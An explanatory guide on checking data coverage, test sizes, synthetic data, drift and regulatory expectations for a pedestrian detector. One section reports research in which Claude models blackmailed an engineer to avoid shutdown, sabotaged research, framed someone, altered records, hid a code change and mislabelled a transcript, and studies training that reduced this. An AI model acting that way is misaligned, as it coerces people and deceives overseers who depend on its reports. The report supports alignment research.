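| Check resistance to small disturbances in use | Generated inputs near labelled examples, by operational profile | Cell error rates weighted by profile shares | Error in the tested cells, and the share of the profile left untested |

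## Checking coverage, and regions that cannot be covered

Suppose the pedestrian team has divided its 1,000 labels according to harm. It has added 480 rainy-night frames and 120 clear-night frames to the training set, which now has 9,600 frames, and 400 frames to the test set. After retraining the detector, the team has to check whether the gap has closed. It also has to decide what to do about conditions for which it has no frames.

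### Measuring the gap again

The team first repeats its comparison with deployment.

| Region | Share of deployment | Training frames | Density ratio before | Density ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50% | 7,200 | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| Rainy day | 20% | 1,350 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| Clear night | 20% | 525 | 4.44 | 3.66 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 525 | 20 | 1.83 |

The ratio for rainy nights has fallen from 20 to 1.8. But the team chose the frames with this same grid, so the ratio was bound to fall whatever the frames showed. A better check uses a second representation that played no part in the selection. For example, the team could use street maps to separate lit roads from unlit ones. Suppose it finds this:

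| Rainy nights | Share of deployment | Training frames | Density ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit roads | 7% | 504 | 1.3 |
| Unlit roads | 3% | 21 | 14 |

The new recordings came mostly from cities, so the team has closed the gap on lit roads, but most of the gap on unlit roads remains.

Two representations may still be too few. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report from a research project for Europe's aviation regulator, tested methods for checking whether data sets are complete and representative. It broke the problem down into more than fifteen factors, and no method it tried could isolate even some of them. It concluded that no single tool is enough and that experts have to interpret the results.

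In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the regulator EASA (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency) also warns that a team that picks its checking method after seeing the data may pick one that confirms what it hoped for. EASA therefore recommends deciding first what the method has to achieve. The pedestrian team could write down its second representation and the ratio it will accept before it orders any labels.

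### Testing on fresh deployment examples

The team should draw its new test frames from whole drives set aside before it started looking for sparse regions, so that those drives played no part in choosing the training frames.

EASA asks that test data in safety-related applications share no data points with the training or validation data. That rule is too weak for video if taken literally, because consecutive frames are different data points even though they are almost identical. Separating the data by drive is stricter.

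Suppose the company set the limits in advance, and the retrained detector then gave the results below. The upper bound is the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

| Region | Test labels | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Company's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Rainy day | 219 | 11 | 5.0% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Clear night | 151 | 14 | 9.3% | 14.1% | 15% |
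| Rainy night | 230 | 40 | 17.4% | 22.0% | 20% |

The estimated deployment error is 5.6%, with a standard error of 0.66 points, so the detector is well within the company's overall limit of 10%. It also passes in three regions. On rainy nights the observed error rate is below the limit, but the upper bound is above it, so the team cannot yet claim the detector meets the limit there.

The team should also look for a pattern in the 40 rainy-night errors. Suppose 69 of the 230 test frames come from unlit roads, and 24 of the errors are in those frames. The error rate is then 35% on unlit roads and 10% on lit ones. The next frames to be labelled should come from unlit roads, because more rainy-night frames from the city would do little to reduce the errors there.

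### When to stop buying labels

The simplest rule for stopping applies when a test finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors on 300 test examples, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. To show that the error rate is below 1% in each of four regions, a team therefore needs about 300 labelled test examples per region, or 1,200 in all, provided the model makes no errors on them. If it makes any, the team needs more labels to support the same claim.

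| Errors found | Labels needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

To pass, a model usually needs a true error rate well below the limit. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 examples without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A team that expects a few errors should plan for a larger test from the start.

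The rule also assumes the examples are independent. If 300 frames come from 30 drives, and the detector tends to get all the frames of a drive right or all of them wrong, the team has little more than 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then closer to 10% than to 1%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If five versions of a detector each have a true error rate of exactly 1%, and the team tests each on 299 fresh examples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A team that plans for up to five attempts can keep 95% confidence overall by requiring 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 error-free examples instead of 299. Retesting on the same examples after studying the errors is even less reliable.

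Training labels need a different stopping rule, based on the learning curve. On the curve assumed earlier, more labels cannot bring the rainy-night error below 12%, and reaching 15% would take about 1,100 more training frames. If the company's limit were 10%, the team should instead spend the money on a better sensor or restrict where the detector may operate.

### When the measured gap closes and the real one remains

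A team can close a measured gap with examples that teach the model little, such as hundreds of nearly identical frames or a region's easiest cases. Errors on a test can also fall without the model learning much, if the team collects training examples that closely resemble the test.

An experiment on language models shows the second problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found that models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats even though the model also had to act through software tools, as it did in the dilemmas.

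They gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, answered without the harmful action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
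| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More dilemmas of this kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The dilemmas in the first three kinds of training had the same structure as the tests, but in the advice training a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on advice worked about as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, using one twenty-eighth as much data.

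A separate automated audit covered a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce bad behaviour on held-out audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. They saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

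Other broad training also carried over. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of breadth. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The released models also differed in many other ways. The experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to an image classifier, which learns from labels without explanations.

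Once a team has trained on cases like those in the test, a good score is weak evidence about other cases. Even a broad set of tests can miss failures. Anthropic later simulated many uses beyond the original blackmail tests and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

The pedestrian team faces a version of this problem if it collects training frames that resemble its past test failures. It should keep a second set of test frames from different roads, cities or cameras, and never use that set to decide what to collect. If error drops on the first test set but not on the second, the improvement has not carried over to the new conditions.

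### Simulated data for missing regions

Some regions have no real examples to label. Suppose, as before, that fog makes up 2% of deployment and the team has no foggy frames. The team could create some with a simulator or add artificial fog to clear frames. EASA's guidance allows developers to fill gaps with altered or synthetic data.

Whether simulated fog helps depends on how closely it matches real fog. The simulator places each pedestrian, so its labels are correct for its own images. But if its fog is too thin, the detector will learn from outlines that are clearer than those a real camera would record in fog.

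Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, prove that simulated labels alone cannot reveal such an error. Take a model that predicts how far away a pedestrian becomes visible. In clear air, real measurements average 60 metres. In the simulator's fog, the figure is 40 metres, and there are no real measurements in fog. At least two explanations fit all the data:

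| Explanation | True distance in fog | Simulator's error | Simulated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator is accurate | 40 m | 0 m | 40 m |
| The simulated fog is too thin | 25 m | +15 m | 40 m |

A million more simulated frames would not help, because both explanations predict the same labels for them.

The proof is for linear models and takes only one line. Let θ be the true parameters, X_s the features of the simulated examples and d the systematic error in their labels. Let v be a direction in feature space, such as fog, in which the real data do not vary at all. Then for any number c,

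X_s(θ + cv) + (d − cX_s v) = X_s θ + d.

So a different true rule, θ + cv, combined with a different label error, gives the same simulated labels. It also gives the same real labels, because v has no effect on the real examples. Only further information, such as some real labels from fog, can show which rule is right.

If a region has a few real examples, a team can work out how much simulated data to add. In the simplest case, with one feature that has the same value in every frame, the model's expected squared error is

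σ²/(n + m) + δ² × (m/(n + m))²,

where n is the number of real frames, m the number of simulated ones, σ² the random noise in each label and δ the simulator's systematic error. The left-hand term falls as the team adds simulated frames, but the right-hand term rises.

Suppose there are 45 real frames, and δ² is twice the squared error from the real frames alone. Adding 15 simulated frames is then best, and lowers the squared error by 12.5%. Adding 45 gives no benefit, and adding 1,000 almost doubles the squared error. If the simulator had no systematic error, every extra frame would help.

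Ba and colleagues use the theory to build a selection method that rejects harmful synthetic examples using a small set of real labelled ones. The method chose better solutions than competing methods for training a language model to solve school mathematics problems. This result supports checking synthetic data against real labels, but does not show that the method would work for fog.

The pedestrian team can use simulation to find obvious failures and prepare for fog before any arrives, but it should not report an error rate for real fog from simulated frames alone. EASA similarly says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. It makes an exception for models that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, because developers can generate test data from the original.

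### Collecting real examples in stages

The team can safely collect frames in real fog by running the detector without giving it any control. The team could then let the detector operate in light fog with a trained driver, and move to thicker fog only after the detector passes a test on fresh frames from the previous stage.

This can take a long time. If 2% of drives are foggy, the team needs about 15,000 drives to record 300 foggy ones. A fleet of 100 cars each making two drives a day would need 75 days, and longer if the trial misses the foggy season. Sending cars to places where the forecast predicts fog would be faster, but those drives might overrepresent a few valleys or one type of fog.

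### Refusing inputs and narrowing the conditions of use

Until the team has enough real examples, the car can hand control to the driver or another system in fog instead of relying on the detector. To do this, it needs a monitor that recognises fog. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of foggy frames and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Share of all frames |
|---|---|
| Foggy and handed over | 1.8% |
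| Not foggy but handed over | 1.0% |
| Foggy and missed by the monitor | 0.2% |

If the detector is wrong on half of all foggy frames, the monitor reduces their contribution to deployment error from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the car hands over 2.8% of frames, about a third of them unnecessarily. The team should report the share of frames handed over along with the error on the remaining frames, because a detector can get a very low error rate by handing over every difficult frame.

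The monitor should use independent information, such as visibility sensors or weather reports, as well as the detector's own confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The team also has to test what happens after the handover. A driver who has to take over suddenly in thick fog may react too late, so the car may need to slow down or hand over before the fog gets dense.

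A more permanent option is to narrow the conditions in which the detector may operate. EASA lets the permitted conditions for a machine-learning component be narrower than those for the whole system, for example with stricter weather limits. The permitted range of one condition can also depend on another. The company could therefore let the detector run on rainy days and clear nights, but not on rainy nights.

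On the test results above, excluding rainy nights would lower the detector's average error from 5.6% to 4.3%, because the detector would be used only in the other three regions. But it would then be unavailable for a tenth of driving, when pedestrians may be hardest for the driver to see. The company therefore has to compare the detector with what would replace it on rainy nights. A weak detector could still be better than none if it only adds warnings, but it could be worse if it lets the driver stop watching the road.

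A restriction works only if the car can enforce it, because a sentence in the manual will not stop someone from using the detector when it starts to rain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining the operating limits of aviation models by the kinds of data they can encounter, with an aircraft's flight envelope as its example. For the detector, this would mean a limit the car can check, such as a measured rain rate, instead of "bad weather".

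The team still needs labels close to the limit, because conditions may worsen before the system switches off. In exceptional cases, EASA allows developers to design a component for a slightly wider range than the whole system will use, to improve the component's performance within the system's range. The team could therefore train the detector on some rain heavier than the limit.

### Monitoring drift and buying labels again

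Even a well-covered deployment distribution can change. The rainy season may begin, the company may sell cars in a new country, or people may start riding a new kind of scooter. EASA's guidance calls for methods to detect and address such drift. The pedestrian team can monitor several signals:

- the share of inputs in each region, and the share that fits no known region
- how well a classifier can separate this month's inputs from the earlier deployment sample
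- how often the monitor refuses an input
- driver interventions, near misses and complaints
- the error rate on a small random sample of newly labelled inputs

All but the last are available without labelling frames. They can show that something has changed, but a change in inputs doesn't always require new labels. Suppose rainy nights rise from 10% to 20% of driving in winter, and clear days fall from 50% to 40%. If the error within each region stays the same, deployment error rises from 5.6% to 7.1%. The team can calculate this from the test labels it already has. It needs new training labels only if the higher error is unacceptable and more labels can reduce it.

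The team needs new labels if a new kind of input appears, if conditions change within a region, or if the labelling rule changes. The region counts may not show the last two. For example, as a camera lens gets scratched, rainy nights can become harder without becoming more common. The team should keep buying labels for a few randomly chosen inputs even when the input counts look stable.

With samples this small, a team can take months to notice even a large change. Suppose the team labels 30 independent rainy-night frames each month and raises an alarm if the detector gets at least ten wrong. If the error rate stayed at 17.4%, the team would have a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate rose to 30%, the team would have a 41% chance of noticing in the first month and about an 80% chance within three months. A team that needs a faster warning has to label more frames or watch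 for incidents it can learn about sooner.

After an alarm, the team should first draw a larger random sample from the affected region. If that sample confirms the problem, the team returns to the start of the procedure, compares the new deployment data with its development set, and divides a new labelling budget. It also needs fresh test labels after retraining.

### What standards and law ask for

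Reviewers can ask for evidence of these checks, but the main guidance documents leave most methods and thresholds to the developer. The pedestrian detector is closest to the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024. It treats data as part of the safety process, from setting requirements for a data set to maintaining it after release, but does not specify how many examples each region needs.

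Developers following York's AMLAS guidance set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, justify those requirements, and show that the data meet them. A reviewer would expect the pedestrian team to explain why 525 rainy-night training frames are enough, but the guidance has no standard answer to compare theirs with. Both documents are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them.

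EASA's guidance is more detailed, although it covers aviation. To check completeness, a developer can divide the input space into boxes and count the examples in each. The guidance suggests checking whether the data represent deployment by using statistical tests for simple quantities, such as altitude or image brightness, and other methods for whole images. It also calls for an independent test set, with stricter independence for more critical systems.

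The developer still has to choose among these methods and set acceptable performance levels for the model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA states objectives but does not specify the tools or processes for meeting them.

One objective shows how hard this can be. EASA asks developers to put a numerical bound on the gap between a model's error during development and its error in use. A classical formula gives

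gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n],

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the model's flexibility and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 9,600 training frames, a 5% chance of failure and a d of only 1,000, the bound is about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Large neural networks usually have a far higher d. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and points to bounds based on test data as an alternative. The 3/n rule is the simplest example.

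EASA is still developing its rules. The second issue of its guidance dates from March 2024, and the agency put a proposed third issue out for comment in June 2026. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that reviewers can already ask, including what the system should not be used for, how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect drift.

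Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is law, but its requirements do not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an overview by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The European Union postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help developers comply.

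Article 10 will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in a type-approved car, because the Act leaves vehicles and aircraft mainly to their own sector's rules, which have to take its requirements into account. Developers of systems that Article 10 does cover must state their assumptions about what the data represent and assess whether they have enough suitable data. They can meet the article's requirements with a combination of data sets, so they can add a targeted set to an older one instead of replacing it.

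| Document | Status in late 2026 | Does it set a method? | Does it set a number of examples or a maximum error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | It sets a process, and the developer chooses the techniques | No |
| AMLAS | Voluntary | It sets a process and the evidence to produce | No |
| EASA's guidance | Second issue published, third issue proposed | It suggests several methods | No, the developer sets acceptable levels |
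| Article 10 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |

The company therefore has to set and justify its own limits. It should record these limits before it sees the test results, along with the regions, the number of independent test examples, the confidence level and the action it will take if a region fails. A reviewer can then check whether the team followed its plan or relaxed the limit for rainy nights after seeing an upper bound of 22%.
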